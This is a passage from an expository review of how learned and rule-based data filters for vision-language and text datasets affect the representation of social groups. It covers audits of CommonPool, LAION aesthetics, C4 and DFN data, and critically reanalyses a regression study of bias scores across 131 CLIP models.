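2. A separate CLIP model learns from the batch, with more influence from pairs that have higher weights.
3. The updated CLIP model classifies a batch of ImageNet images.
4. The training procedure adjusts the scoring network to give more weight to the pairs that reduced the error on ImageNet.

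Filtering with this network led to 31.6% accuracy on ImageNet, the target of the optimisation, compared with 28.2% for filtering by the CLIP score of OpenAI's ViT-B/32. However, the average over 38 tasks was slightly lower, at 32.3% compared with 32.7%. When the researchers combined this score with eleven others, keeping the top 10% of pairs instead of the top 20% also raised ImageNet accuracy but lowered the average.

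One result from the same paper suggests that the exact choice of benchmark may matter less. Adding training data from 22 of DataComp's tasks to the ImageNet target made no significant difference in performance. The comparison covered only accuracy, so the selected pairs may still have differed in who and what they showed.

*Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026), a theoretical paper on training language models, describes this kind of selection mathematically. One linear classifier determines the training labels, and a second, at an angle to the first, represents the task on which researchers judge the model. A selection rule aimed at that task is more likely to remove examples whose labels conflict with it. A similar rule for image captions could exclude correct descriptions that differ from the benchmark's usage, such as "football" for a picture of what ImageNet calls a "soccer ball".

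Developers also choose rule-based filters by their benchmark results, so this mechanism is not unique to learned filters. But learned filters can adapt more closely, since even a small CLIP model has about 150 million parameters, while a caption-length rule has one number to adjust.

The effects of language and image content are hard to separate because an Indonesian caption often accompanies a picture taken in Indonesia. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) uses translation to separate them. The researchers scored web images with a DFN, once with the original caption and once with its English translation, and built training sets from the top-scoring pairs under each method. If the photo of the old bicycle outside an Indonesian shop fails with its original caption but passes with the English one, the language caused the failure. If it fails both times,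 the cause may be the picture, the translation or an inaccurate caption.

### When removing mismatched captions helps

Learned filters could also reduce some kinds of bias, because removing wrong captions may most benefit the groups that have many of them. The theory of teacher-based filtering, in which one trained model selects training data for another, gives a rough idea of when this would happen.

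Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, analyse a simplified, linear version of CLIP. Each image and caption expresses a hidden concept plus noise. In a fraction η of the n pairs, both express the same concept. In the rest, the caption belongs to a different concept chosen at random. The teacher learns from half of the unfiltered data and selects pairs from the other half. Leaving out constants, they show that the error of the final model behaves as follows:

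- Without filtering: 1 / (η√n)
- With filtering, when η is fairly large: 1 / √(ηn)
- With filtering, when η is very small: 1 / √n

If a quarter of the pairs match, the error is four times what it would be with perfectly matched data. Filtering reduces that to twice. The filtering can be done by a teacher model trained on the unfiltered pairs, without an outside model such as OpenAI's CLIP, as long as there is enough data for the teacher to learn something useful.

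These formulas also suggest that a group can gain from a filter that discards some of its accurate pairs. Suppose a group has 10,000 pairs, half of them with the wrong caption, and the model learns about it separately from other groups. Without filtering, the error is proportional to 1/(0.5 × 100), or 0.020. A perfect filter leaves 5,000 accurate pairs and an error of 0.014. If the filter also discards half of the accurate pairs, 2,500 remain and the error returns to 0.020. More generally, such a filter helps the group if the share of its accurate pairs that pass is higher than η. Representation bias could therefore increase while performance disparity decreases, since the group would appear less often but the model would recognise it better.

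A small difference in how much signal the teacher captures from each group's pairs could create a gap in their scores. In one simulation by Pareek and colleagues, with 16 hidden dimensions and almost no noise, matching pairs have an average score of 16 and a standard deviation of about 5.7. Under their equations, if the teacher captured 7% less of the signal in one group's pairs, that group's average score would fall by about 1.1, or 0.2 standard deviations. This calculation goes beyond what they proved, because their model has no social groups and the teacher understands every concept equally well. They do warn that filtering can worsen bias by selecting some subpopulations more than others.

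*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025), a more general theory of data selection, derives conditions under which training on only the easiest or only the hardest examples beats training on everything. The best choice depends on how reliable the scoring model is, as well as on the amount of data and the quality of the labels, and it can change abruptly as these vary. A preference for easy, typical pairs may therefore improve training with one data pool and harm it with another.

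The assumption that mismatches are random is especially important for stereotypes. Random captions weaken every association in the data, including stereotyped ones, so removing them could strengthen a model's stereotypes as well as make its knowledge more accurate. Removing systematic errors can instead weaken a harmful association, for example if spam pages often attach sexual keywords to ordinary photographs of women. But the score is least likely to catch wrong captions that seem plausible. A photograph of a male hospital porter captioned "doctor" might pass easily, while a correctly captioned photograph of a female surgeon with the same caption scores lower.

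## Audits of what filters keep and discard

Researchers can check a filter without training a new model by applying it to a candidate pool, sorting the image-text pairs into groups and comparing the groups' pass rates. Hong and colleagues carried out the most detailed audit of this kind for image-text data. They scored all 12.8 million pairs in the smallest version of CommonPool with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 CLIP model and kept the top 30% (3.84 million). LAION-5B and DataComp-1B both use a similar filtering step.

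CommonPool contains no information about who appears in its pictures, so Hong and colleagues inferred it. They searched captions for identity words, labelled faces with software, identified the captions' languages and looked at the websites the image-text pairs came from.

### Identity words in captions

Captions with the words "homosexual", "lesbian", "transgender", "gay" or "bisexual" passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words. The search terms are mostly English words, and English captions passed more often than others, so the 30% average is not a useful benchmark. Of the captions with "woman" or "women", 61% passed.

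The audit doesn't show why LGBTQ+ words did worse. One possibility is that sexual orientation is rarely visible in a photograph, so even an accurate caption may get a low score.

Developers would want to exclude some of the captions that have low pass rates. Hong and colleagues found 211 sexually explicit captions from adult websites in a sample of CommonPool, and only 11 of them (5%) passed. They still count this as a failure, because at that rate the full pool would contribute 250,000 to 450,000 explicit captions to the filtered dataset.

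Hong and colleagues also looked for stereotypes by comparing, for each common word, captions that also mentioned women with captions that also mentioned men. Captions with "queen", "girl" or "valentines" passed the filter more often when they mentioned women, while those with "technology", "career" or "tall" passed more often when they mentioned men. We would expect this if pairs that fit a stereotype get higher scores. But they picked out the words with the largest gaps, and some of those gaps are probably due to chance. "Texas" and "comfortable" were also on the men's list, and neither is an obvious stereotype.

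### Gender, age and race in faces

As described earlier, filtering raised the surplus of male-labelled faces from 42.1% to 63.9% in the images that Amazon's software labelled. The cause was a difference of 3.8 percentage points in pass rates, which the published figures put at roughly 28.6% for male-labelled faces and 24.8% for female-labelled ones. A simple formula connects pass rates to the make-up of the filtered data:

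share after filtering = share before filtering × (group's pass rate ÷ average pass rate)

By this formula, the female-labelled share fell from 41.3% to 37.9%. Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification, in which a group that was already scarce in the pool loses a larger proportion of its pairs. They suggest the filter may be reproducing the make-up of CLIP's unreleased training data.

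A second labelling method gave a smaller gap. Hong and colleagues compared the CLIP vector of each face with those of 597 people who had reported their own gender and race, and assigned a label based on the most similar faces. The filter kept 847 of 3,070 male-labelled images (27.6%) and 608 of 2,444 female-labelled ones (24.9%). Male-labelled images outnumbered female-labelled ones by 26% before filtering and by 39% after.

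The overall figures combine opposite patterns by age. Among young people, female-labelled faces were more common than male-labelled ones and passed the filter more often. Above the age of 20, the reverse was true, and older women had especially low pass rates. Both patterns fit exclusion amplification, since the larger group passed more often each time, but they don't fit the simpler claim that the filter disfavours women.

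The results for race don't fit exclusion amplification. Faces labelled Black passed most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian faces. White-labelled faces made up 66.8% of the sample but passed less often than the much smaller Black and Latino groups. Among Black-labelled faces, the pass rate was 35% for men and 29% for women.

These racial labels come only from the second method, which was 90.6% accurate on a test set of 160 portraits but 65% accurate for Latina women. Web photographs vary more than portraits, so the error rate in CommonPool may be higher. The method also relies on CLIP's vectors, so it shows how the filter treats the faces that CLIP places near a group.

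### Language and region

The largest measured difference was between languages. English captions made up 35.5% of a sample of 100,000, and 48% of them passed filtering. If 30% of the whole sample passed, then about 20% of the captions in other languages passed, and English made up about 57% of the captions kept. Western European languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French had the next-highest pass rates. Among languages with at least 100 captions, the more common a language was in the pool, the more often its captions passed.

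The bell-curve model from the previous section allows a rough comparison of these gaps. The language gap, 48% versus 20%, corresponds to a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations in average score. That is nearly seven times the gender gap in Amazon's labels, which corresponds to about 0.12.

A rule can remove far more non-English text than a learned filter. Gadre and colleagues' basic filter removes all non-English captions, while the CLIP-score filter keeps about a fifth of them. Replacing the rule with the learned filter would therefore increase the variety of languages, even though the learned filter strongly favours English.

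Pass rates by country were similarly skewed toward the West. Among web domains with at least 10,000 pairs, those with the highest pass rates were mainly from Western countries, and those with the lowest were mostly from elsewhere. Pass rates by server location showed the same pattern, although many websites use servers in another country. When Hong and colleagues repeated the analysis with English captions only, the gap shrank and some non-Western regions had high pass rates. Language therefore explains part of the regional gap, but apparently not all of it.

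Images with more recent web addresses were somewhat more likely to pass a filter based on OpenAI's CLIP, which goes against the earlier suggestion that such a filter could favour older events. The dates are imprecise because they record when the Internet Archive first saved each address, and they are available for only 22.7% of the addresses.

### What a gap in pass rates says about its cause

Hong and colleagues treat the groups they inferred with caution. Face-analysis software makes more errors for some groups than for others, its gender labels are binary, and race and gender are not purely visual traits. Identity words are also a rough guide to who is in a picture. The researchers dropped "black" and "white" from their analysis after finding that these words mostly described clothing.

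They also warn that a gap in pass rates doesn't prove that an image-text pair failed because of the group it shows. Pictures of different groups may come from different kinds of website, and some kinds have better alt-text. Stock-photo sites had a pass rate 20 percentage points higher than any other category.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter keeps 60% of pairs from stock-photo sites and 20% of pairs from blogs, regardless of who is pictured. If 30% of the pictures of young women and 10% of the pictures of older women come from stock-photo sites, and the rest come from blogs, the filter will keep 32% of the pictures of young women and 24% of those of older women. The filtered dataset would contain a smaller proportion of older women, even though their age had no direct effect on the score.

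The cause of a gap affects the comparison with rule-based filters. Rules about caption length or image size could produce a similar gap if it comes from differences between websites, but not if it comes from the way CLIP interprets faces or words. Hong and colleagues leave the question of cause to later research.

### Aesthetic scorers

Developers of image generators often apply another learned filter, which rates how attractive an image looks. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a small network that takes an image's CLIP vector and predicts how people would rate the image from 1 to 10. It does not use the caption. LAION, the organisation behind LAION-5B, used it to select about 1.2 billion images with English captions and scores of at least 4.5, and Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on those images.

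*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, January 2026) audited this predictor. It focused on the roughly 625,000 images that score at least 6.5, a subset researchers often use to represent high quality. Only about one in 1,900 of the 1.2 billion images scores that high, so even a small difference in average score could create a large difference in pass rates.

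Their measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which in this setting is the logarithm of a relative pass rate:

PMI = log (pass rate of captions with the word ÷ average pass rate)

A positive value means that captions with the word pass more often than average. "Woman" and "women" had the highest value of the identity words and appeared in 15,706 captions in the top subset. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people had lower pass rates. "Gay" appeared in 102 of the selected captions, "lesbian" in 20 and "non-binary" in none. Captions that mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians passed more often than those that mentioned Jews or Muslims.

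On gender, this result differs in direction from the face results for the CLIP-score filter, which kept a smaller proportion of female-labelled faces. The two audits don't directly contradict each other, because one is based on captions and the other on faces, but they show that learned filters have no single, predictable effect on the representation of women.

Keeping more images of women isn't necessarily an improvement. Taylor and colleagues argue that the predictor reproduces the "male gaze" of Western art, in which painters depicted women for the pleasure of male viewers. They didn't measure how the selected images portray women, so this part of their argument is an interpretation.

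They also used the predictor to score 249,351 images from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored at least 6.5, and none of those came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. But the Asian art department had 60, more than any other, and all 30,011 Greek and Roman images scored below 6.5. A preference for realistic, two-dimensional pictures would explain much of this pattern, since the high-scoring images included many Japanese woodblock prints and the low-scoring ones included many photographs of objects.

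The predictor's training data may explain some of its preferences. About 60% of the images came from an English-language photography competition website. Most of the rest were computer-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and 18 volunteers rated the remaining 6%.

### An experiment on skin tone

Pass-rate audits compare different pictures, which vary in many ways besides the people in them. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) avoids this problem by lightening or darkening the skin in each picture in small steps, leaving all other pixels unchanged, and recording how the score changes. The experiment tested the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor and three other scorers (PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2) on 210 real faces from FairFace and 54 computer-generated ones.

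With generated faces, the LAION predictor appeared to strongly favor darker skin. When Xu used it to pick the best of four images, the chosen skin tone was 26.1 degrees darker on a standard scale of skin lightness, or about one skin type in the six-type classification that dermatologists use. With real faces, the shift was 0.2 degrees toward lighter skin and was not statistically significant.

On real faces, the LAION predictor and PickScore usually scored the original photograph higher than versions with lighter or darker skin. Changing the lightness of the background lowered the score by a similar amount. Xu concludes that these scorers mainly penalise changes to the original image rather than a particular skin tone.

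Two scorers still showed small effects of skin tone. PickScore shifted the choice 3.2 degrees towards darker skin, and HPSv2 shifted it 4.3 degrees towards lighter skin. HPSv2 was also the only scorer whose response clearly differed between FairFace's racial groups, although 30 photographs per group is too few to rule out smaller differences for the others.

Xu argues that audits based only on generated images can get both the direction and the size of a bias wrong. This criticism doesn't apply to the LAION and CommonPool audits, which used images from the web. Xu also says the experiment isn't evidence for or against Taylor and colleagues' findings about gender and LGBTQ+ people, because it didn't change any captions.

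The experiment is also narrower than a pass-rate audit. A scorer unaffected by skin tone could still discard more pictures of darker-skinned people if, for example, more of those pictures were blurred. The LAION predictor penalised blur about six times as strongly as changes in skin tone. Skin tone is also only one part of how people perceive race. Xu cites another 2026 audit, by Abdel Magid and others, which compared matched images of people from different groups and found that HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest.

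### Rule-based and learned filters for text

Hong and colleagues didn't test a rule-based filter, so the best evidence on rules comes from datasets used to train language models. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied C4, a large collection of English web pages. Its developers had removed every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. This is about as simple as a filter can be, and it had very unequal effects:

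| Variety of English, as estimated by a classifier | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The list also removed many harmless pages. Only 31% of the removed pages were in largely sexual clusters, while others covered medicine, science or law. Pages with words for sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages with words for race or ethnicity. In a sample of removed pages that Dodge and colleagues read, 36% of those that mentioned "gay" and 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual.

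Hong and colleagues used the same identity words for their CLIP audit, and Taylor and colleagues built on those words for theirs. A word list, a CLIP-score filter and an aesthetic scorer all removed a disproportionate share of text about LGBTQ+ people, so this exclusion is not unique to learned filters.

The figures for dialect are less certain because the classifier makes many mistakes. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language to check C4 texts that the classifier had assigned to it. The speakers found recognisable features of the language in fewer than half of the texts, and many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. However, a separate analysis of grammar also found that the word list reduced every feature of African American Language that the researchers measured. Deas and colleagues tested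 16 automated filters, and most were more likely to keep text in the English associated with White Americans than text in African American Language.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the learned quality filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and applied it to 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter scores a text by how closely it resembles Wikipedia, books and popular web pages rather than ordinary web text.

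Schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas got slightly higher scores. Doubling local home values raised a school's average score by about one percentage point, as did a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. Together, the demographic factors explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Topic had a much larger effect, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring about 35 points higher than pieces about food. A filter can therefore favour some communities because of what they write about, without detecting anything about the writers.

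In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) provide the closest side-by-side comparison of rule-based and learned filters. They applied both types to the same pages, collected from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. The rules came from DeepMind's Gopher language model and covered features such as page length, repetition and symbols. The five learned filters scored pages by their similarity to trusted sources, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 10% under each.

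| Filter | Pages removed overall | Topic with the most removed | Role with the most removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher rules | About 28% | Women's fashion, 47% | Jewelry designer, 42% |
| Learned: Wikipedia, web pages and books | 10% | Homes, 21% | Home inspector, 33% |
| Learned: pages popular on Reddit | 10% | Real estate, 20% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Learned: pages cited by Wikipedia | 10% | Blogs, 21% | Quilter, 25% |
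| Learned: Wikipedia classifier | 10% | Cleaning services, 22% | Wedding planner, 21% |
| Learned: Wikipedia language model | 10% | Women's fashion, 24% | Jewelry designer, 17% |

The raw percentages are hard to compare because the rules removed almost three times as many pages. The bell-curve model roughly corrects for this. For the worst-affected topic, the removal rates correspond to a gap from the average page of about 0.5 standard deviations for the rules and 0.4 to 0.6 for the learned filters. For the worst-affected role, the gaps are about 0.4 for the rules and 0.3 to 0.8 for the learned filters. Both of the rules' gaps fall within the learned filters' ranges, and the choice of trusted source matters at least as much as the choice between rules and learned filters.

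The rules also had small regional effects, removing 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. Language detectors can have a larger effect. One detector, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, even though an earlier step had selected pages that were probably in English. Some of the affected pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names that the detectors didn't recognise as English.

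Lucy and colleagues didn't examine race or gender because few people state them on an "about" page. Text filters also score only the writing, not how well it matches an image. The results show that rules can be as uneven as learned filters, but not how the two compare for pictures of people.

### The missing audit of DFN-2B

Hong and colleagues tested only one CLIP-score filter, at one threshold, and no DFN. No audit of DFN-2B's pass rates by group appears to have been published, even though it belongs to the DFN family of datasets, which Ghate and colleagues linked with the highest bias. The CLIP results can't replace such an audit, because the DFN's additional training could have widened, narrowed or reversed any of the gaps.

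Researchers could use DFN-2B's published index numbers to audit what the DFN keeps and discards. They could apply Hong and colleagues' labelling methods to a sample of the pool and compare the DFN with a CLIP-score filter and a rule-based filter.

A fair comparison would need all three filters to keep the same share of the pool, because strictness alone can widen gaps in pass rates. As published, the DFN keeps 15%, the CLIP-score filter 30% and the basic rules about 23%. Researchers would also need to test the English-language rule separately from the other basic rules, because it could otherwise dominate the results for region.

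Even a complete audit would describe only the data. The theory in the previous section suggests that a model can become more accurate on a group after a filter removes some of the group's pairs, if many of those pairs had the wrong caption. We can't infer from pass rates alone whether a model trained on the remaining pairs recognises the group less well or associates it more strongly with a stereotype.

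## Comparing the bias of finished models

Some researchers study what models learn from filtered data by testing finished models for bias and comparing the datasets used to train them. Ghate and colleagues did this on the largest scale, and their results are the main evidence for the claim that neural filters lead to more social bias than "heuristic" ones.

The study tested 131 existing models rather than training new ones. Nine came from OpenAI, 29 from an earlier study of how CLIP models improve with scale, and 93 from OpenCLIP, an open-source library of CLIP code and trained models. The models have between 102 million and 5 billion parameters, use 55 architectures and were trained on 26 datasets. Using existing models provides a large sample without the computation needed to train them, but the models differ in many respects besides the filter.

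### How an Embedding Association Test works

Ghate and colleagues measured intrinsic bias with Embedding Association Tests (EATs). These adapt the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures how quickly people respond to pairs of words. An EAT uses the cosine similarities between a model's vectors instead of reaction times.

Each test needs four sets of words or images. Two target sets, X and Y, represent the groups to compare, such as flowers and insects. Two attribute sets, A and B, represent pleasant and unpleasant things. For each target item w, the researchers calculate how much closer it is to the pleasant items than to the unpleasant ones:

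s(w) = average cosine similarity to A − average cosine similarity to B

They then compare the two target sets with an effect size, d:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s across X and Y together)

Here is an example with invented numbers and only two items in each target set:

| Target item | Similarity to pleasant words | Similarity to unpleasant words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
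| Rose | 0.164 | 0.150 | 0.014 |
| Lily | 0.149 | 0.151 | −0.002 |
| Moth | 0.142 | 0.140 | 0.002 |
| Wasp | 0.136 | 0.150 | −0.014 |

The flowers average 0.006 and the insects −0.006, and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.010. The effect size is therefore 0.012 / 0.010, or 1.2, which means the model associates flowers with pleasantness more than it does insects.

Because d measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how strong the associations are, it would still be 1.2 if every value of s were ten times larger. With two sets of equal size, d always lies between −2 and 2. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) proves that these bounds make the size of d comparable between tests, but also that d can miss a bias. If the rose and the moth both scored 0.01, and the lily and the wasp both scored −0.01, d would be zero even though none of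 the items was neutral.

Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, show that d alone can be misleading. They ran a race test on one of OpenAI's CLIP models, comparing images of White and Black people with pleasant and unpleasant words. Images of both groups were closer to the unpleasant words, by 0.02 in each case when rounded to two decimal places. Yet d was 1.05, which looks like a strong bias in favor of White people. When they put the phrase "a picture that brings to mind" before each word, using the same model and images, d became −1.20, an apparent bias in favor of Black people.

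### What the 26 tests cover

Running 26 tests on each of the 131 models gave 3,406 results. Some tests used only images or only text. Others combined the two, for example by comparing photographs of people with pleasant and unpleasant words. The table groups the tests by subject and gives the average effect size across all models.

| Comparison | Tests | Meaning of a positive score | Average d | Standard deviation |
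|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 4 | Flowers more pleasant | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Instruments and weapons | 4 | Instruments more pleasant | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| European Americans and African Americans | 8 | European Americans more pleasant | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Women and men | 6 | Women more pleasant | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Young and old people | 4 | Young people more pleasant | 0.01 | 0.74 |

Ghate and colleagues included eight tests unrelated to people among the 26 as a baseline, because nearly everyone prefers flowers to insects. Their effect sizes are several times larger than those in the social tests. The average effect size for age is almost exactly zero, because models tended to rate older people as more pleasant in images and younger people as more pleasant in text.

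A positive gender score means that the model associates women with pleasantness more than men. Earlier research found the same direction in text, so this is a stereotype, though not the one most readers would expect from the phrase "gender bias". A model could get a high score and still associate men with executives or doctors, since none of the tests covers occupations, crime or competence. The main text lists women as the first group but the appendix lists men first, so anyone who reuses the gender results should check the sign in the released code.

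For the pleasant and unpleasant sets, Ghate and colleagues took the 25 highest- and lowest-rated words from a lexicon of human judgements and placed them in neutral sentences such as "This is the word happy". They chose the images the same way, from a collection of 900 rated by 822 people. Replacing the older sets with these reduced the variance of the results by about 5%, and by a third in the text-only tests.

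Some of the images, however, relate to race or age themselves. The unpleasant ones include two Ku Klux Klan rallies and the pleasant ones include two babies, so the choice of images could affect some of the race and age scores.

### From test scores to dataset coefficients

The average score of each dataset's models would be misleading, because some datasets have mostly large models and others mostly small ones. Ghate and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects regression, which estimates several influences on d at once:

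d = baseline + dataset + architecture + b₁ log(parameters) + b₂ log(dataset size) + adjustments for the type of test + error

The adjustments are the "mixed" part. Scores for flowers and insects are much higher than scores for age, so each type of test gets its own baseline. It also gets its own slopes for model size and dataset size, since larger models might, for example, have higher scores on race tests but not on age tests. Each type of test combines one of five subjects with one of four formats, which differ in their use of images or text. The paper mentions 16 such groups, but the group sizes in its results table imply 20, the number of possible combinations.

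The regression was unstable with all 26 datasets as separate categories, so the researchers merged them into ten families. They chose Conceptual 12M (CC12M) as the reference because they expected it to have the least bias. Each coefficient estimates how much higher d is, on average, for models trained on that family than for models trained on CC12M, after controlling for architecture and size.

| Dataset family | Coefficient | 95% interval | How developers selected the pairs |
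|---|---|---|---|
| DFN | 0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 | Data filtering network |
| CommonPool | 0.399 | 0.191 to 0.608 | Several methods, or no further filter |
| Merged-2B | 0.396 | 0.145 to 0.646 | Mix of public datasets |
| WebLI | 0.387 | 0.149 to 0.625 | Filtered multilingual web data |
| DataComp | 0.360 | 0.149 to 0.571 | CLIP score and image clustering |
| OpenAI's dataset | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 | Word list |
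| LAION | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 | Mainly CLIP score |
| MetaCLIP | 0.314 | 0.096 to 0.532 | Word list with balancing |
| YFCC15M | 0.233 | 0.025 to 0.441 | Flickr photos with English text |
| CC12M | 0 | Reference | Rules, plus image tags from a trained network |

No architecture differed significantly from the reference architecture at the researchers' threshold of p < 0.01, and the number of parameters had no significant effect. Dataset size had a small positive coefficient (0.062, p = 0.037), which would be significant at the more common threshold of 0.05.

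Ghate and colleagues conclude that filters driven by neural networks "tend to exacerbate societal biases even further" than heuristic ones. But their "heuristic" group includes DataComp, which also relies on a CLIP model. Their table also doesn't show consistently higher bias for learned filters. LAION and DataComp, the two families selected mainly with OpenAI's CLIP, have coefficients of 0.333 and 0.360. MetaCLIP and OpenAI's own dataset, the two large families selected with word lists, have coefficients of 0.314 and 0.351. Only the DFN family is clearly higher.

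### Why CC12M is a poor baseline

CC12M differs from the other datasets in ways that could lower its score but have little to do with filtering. Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (*Conceptual 12M*, 2021) used software to find people's names in captions and replaced each one with a generic token. In one caption from a sumo tournament, for example, the token is followed by "was the first US president to attend". The replacement affected about 25% of the captions. The stated purpose was privacy, but Ghate and colleagues suggest that it may also have reduced bias.

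Eight of the 26 association tests represent a group by first names, such as names common among African Americans or older people. CC12M's captions contain few names, so a model trained on them had less opportunity to learn pleasant or unpleasant associations for names. That would lower the baseline and raise the coefficient of every other family, whatever filter its developers used.

CC12M also combines many rules with a learned filter. Changpinyo and colleagues required images to be larger than 400 pixels and no more than 2.5 times as long on one side as on the other, and captions to have between 3 and 256 words, including a noun and a determiner such as "the". They also required some overlap between each caption and the tags that a trained network, Google's image-recognition service, had assigned to the picture.

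The baseline also appears to depend on very few models. The OpenCLIP model list includes only one network trained on CC12M, a ResNet-50 listed under two names. CC12M has 12.4 million pairs, while most of the other datasets have hundreds of millions or billions. If this network learned less about the world in general, it would separate flowers from insects less clearly, which would also lower its average score. The regression adjusts for dataset size, but here the adjustment has to cover a very large gap.

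### Comparing DFN with other web datasets

The weak baseline matters less when we compare two large families with each other. If the estimate for CC12M is 0.1 too low, the coefficients for DFN and DataComp are both 0.1 too high, and the gap between them is still 0.248.

Ghate and colleagues did not report a test of that gap. The two intervals overlap substantially, from 0.380 to 0.571, but this doesn't mean the gap is due to chance, because both intervals include the uncertainty about CC12M, which cancels out when we subtract one coefficient from the other.

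We can roughly estimate the remaining uncertainty from the published figures. LAION's coefficient has a standard error of 0.106 even though dozens of models in the study trained on LAION data, so nearly all of that error must come from something the families share, chiefly the CC12M baseline. If we remove the same amount from the errors for DFN and DataComp, the gap between them has a standard error of about 0.05 and an interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.35. Under the regression's assumptions, DFN probably does score higher than DataComp.

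Those assumptions are generous because the regression has no term for individual models, so it treats the 26 results from one model as if they were independent. The OpenCLIP list has only four DFN models, which would contribute 104 results. If models typically differ by 0.2 in their average score for reasons unrelated to the data, such as the random starting weights, the interval for the gap would widen to about 0.02 to 0.48, and the evidence would be much weaker.

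The four models also all come from Apple, and the same filtering network produced both DFN datasets. Two of the models are versions of one ViT-H/14 for different image sizes. We can't tell from these results whether data filtering networks in general increase the scores, whether this network does, or whether something else in Apple's training method is responsible. For instance, the regression doesn't include the number of training samples, and Apple trained some of its models on about three times the usual 12.8 billion.

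The CommonPool family has the opposite problem, because it combines very different filters. The OpenCLIP list contains 21 CommonPool models:

| Selection from CommonPool | Models |
|---|---|
| No further filter | 4 |
| Basic rules | 3 |
| Words in the caption | 3 |
| Image clustering | 3 |
| CLIP score | 4 |
| LAION's method, which includes a CLIP score | 4 |

Eleven of the 21 models used a learned filter, six used rules and four used the whole pool. The coefficient of 0.399 covers all 21 together, so it can't represent heuristic filtering or any other single approach. If CLIP-score filtering raised the scores and the basic rules lowered them, the effects could cancel out in the average.

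### Does better performance come with more bias?

The researchers also compared the effect sizes with each model's accuracy on VTAB+, a set of 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. The table gives the correlation, r, for each type of test. A dash means the paper's text reports no significant correlation.

| Comparison | Images only | Text only | Groups as images, attributes as text | Groups as text, attributes as images |
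|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Instruments and weapons | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Race | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| Gender | – | −0.27 | −0.51 | – |
| Age | – | – | – | – |

In their abstract, Ghate and colleagues say that intrinsic bias often correlates with performance, with r between 0.3 and 0.8. Almost all of those correlations come from tests about flowers, insects, instruments and weapons. Among the social tests, only one type of race test has a positive correlation, and its r of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation between models.

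The non-human correlations arise because a more accurate model is better at recognising objects such as violins and rifles, so its vectors also reflect more clearly how people feel about those objects. This is fairly harmless, since few users would want a model that associated weapons with pleasantness as strongly as it did instruments.

For gender, the two negative correlations mean that more accurate models favoured women less. The researchers correctly interpret this as a shift towards more positive associations with men, but the shift isn't necessarily an increase in bias. If a less accurate model scores 0.6 and a more accurate one scores 0.1, the second treats women and men more equally. It would be more biased only if its score fell well below zero, and we can't tell from a correlation whether that happened.

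### What the average score leaves out

Each dataset coefficient pools all 26 tests, so accuracy could explain part of the result for DFN. Models trained on DFN perform well on benchmarks, and models that do so tend to score higher on the eight non-human tests.

The eight non-human tests are unlikely to explain the whole gap of 0.248 between DFN and DataComp models, though. Every model was scored on all 26 tests, so the gap is roughly the average difference per test. If it came entirely from the non-human tests, DFN models would have to score 0.81 higher than DataComp models on each. Since d can't exceed 2, the DataComp models could then average no more than 1.19 on those tests, well below the average of about 1.4 for all models. A smaller difference is more plausible. If DFN models scored 0.3 higher on the non-human tests, those tests would explain a little over a third of the gap, and scores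 on the 18 social tests would still differ by about 0.22 on average.

This is a good argument that the DFN result involves people as well as flowers. The similarity of the other large families also provides some support. Seven of them, from MetaCLIP to CommonPool, have coefficients between 0.314 and 0.399, despite different web sources, languages and filters. DFN's coefficient is 0.209 above the highest of these. DFN-2B and DataComp-1B come from the same candidate pool, so differences in their source web pages can't easily explain the gap. The pattern would also fit the earlier suggestion that a network trained on clean, conventional captions favors typical pictures.

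Even so, a higher average doesn't always mean more bias. The regression keeps the sign of d, so it measures movement in the expected direction rather than distance from zero. The average score is negative in three of the 20 types of test: the image-only age test and the tests that compare images of different races or ages with words. If a dataset changed one of those scores from −0.3 to 0, it would remove the measured bias, but the regression would count this as an increase of 0.3, the same as a change from 0.3 to 0.6.

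It is also unclear how much these scores matter in practice. *From Global to Local* (2025) found no consistent correlation between bias in CLIP models and bias in the systems that researchers built on them.

### What a reanalysis could settle

Ghate and colleagues released their code and data, so other researchers could resolve several of these problems without training a model. They could test DFN directly against DataComp, add a term for each model, and report race, gender and age separately. They could repeat the regression with the absolute value of d to see whether DFN models are further from equality or only further in the expected direction.

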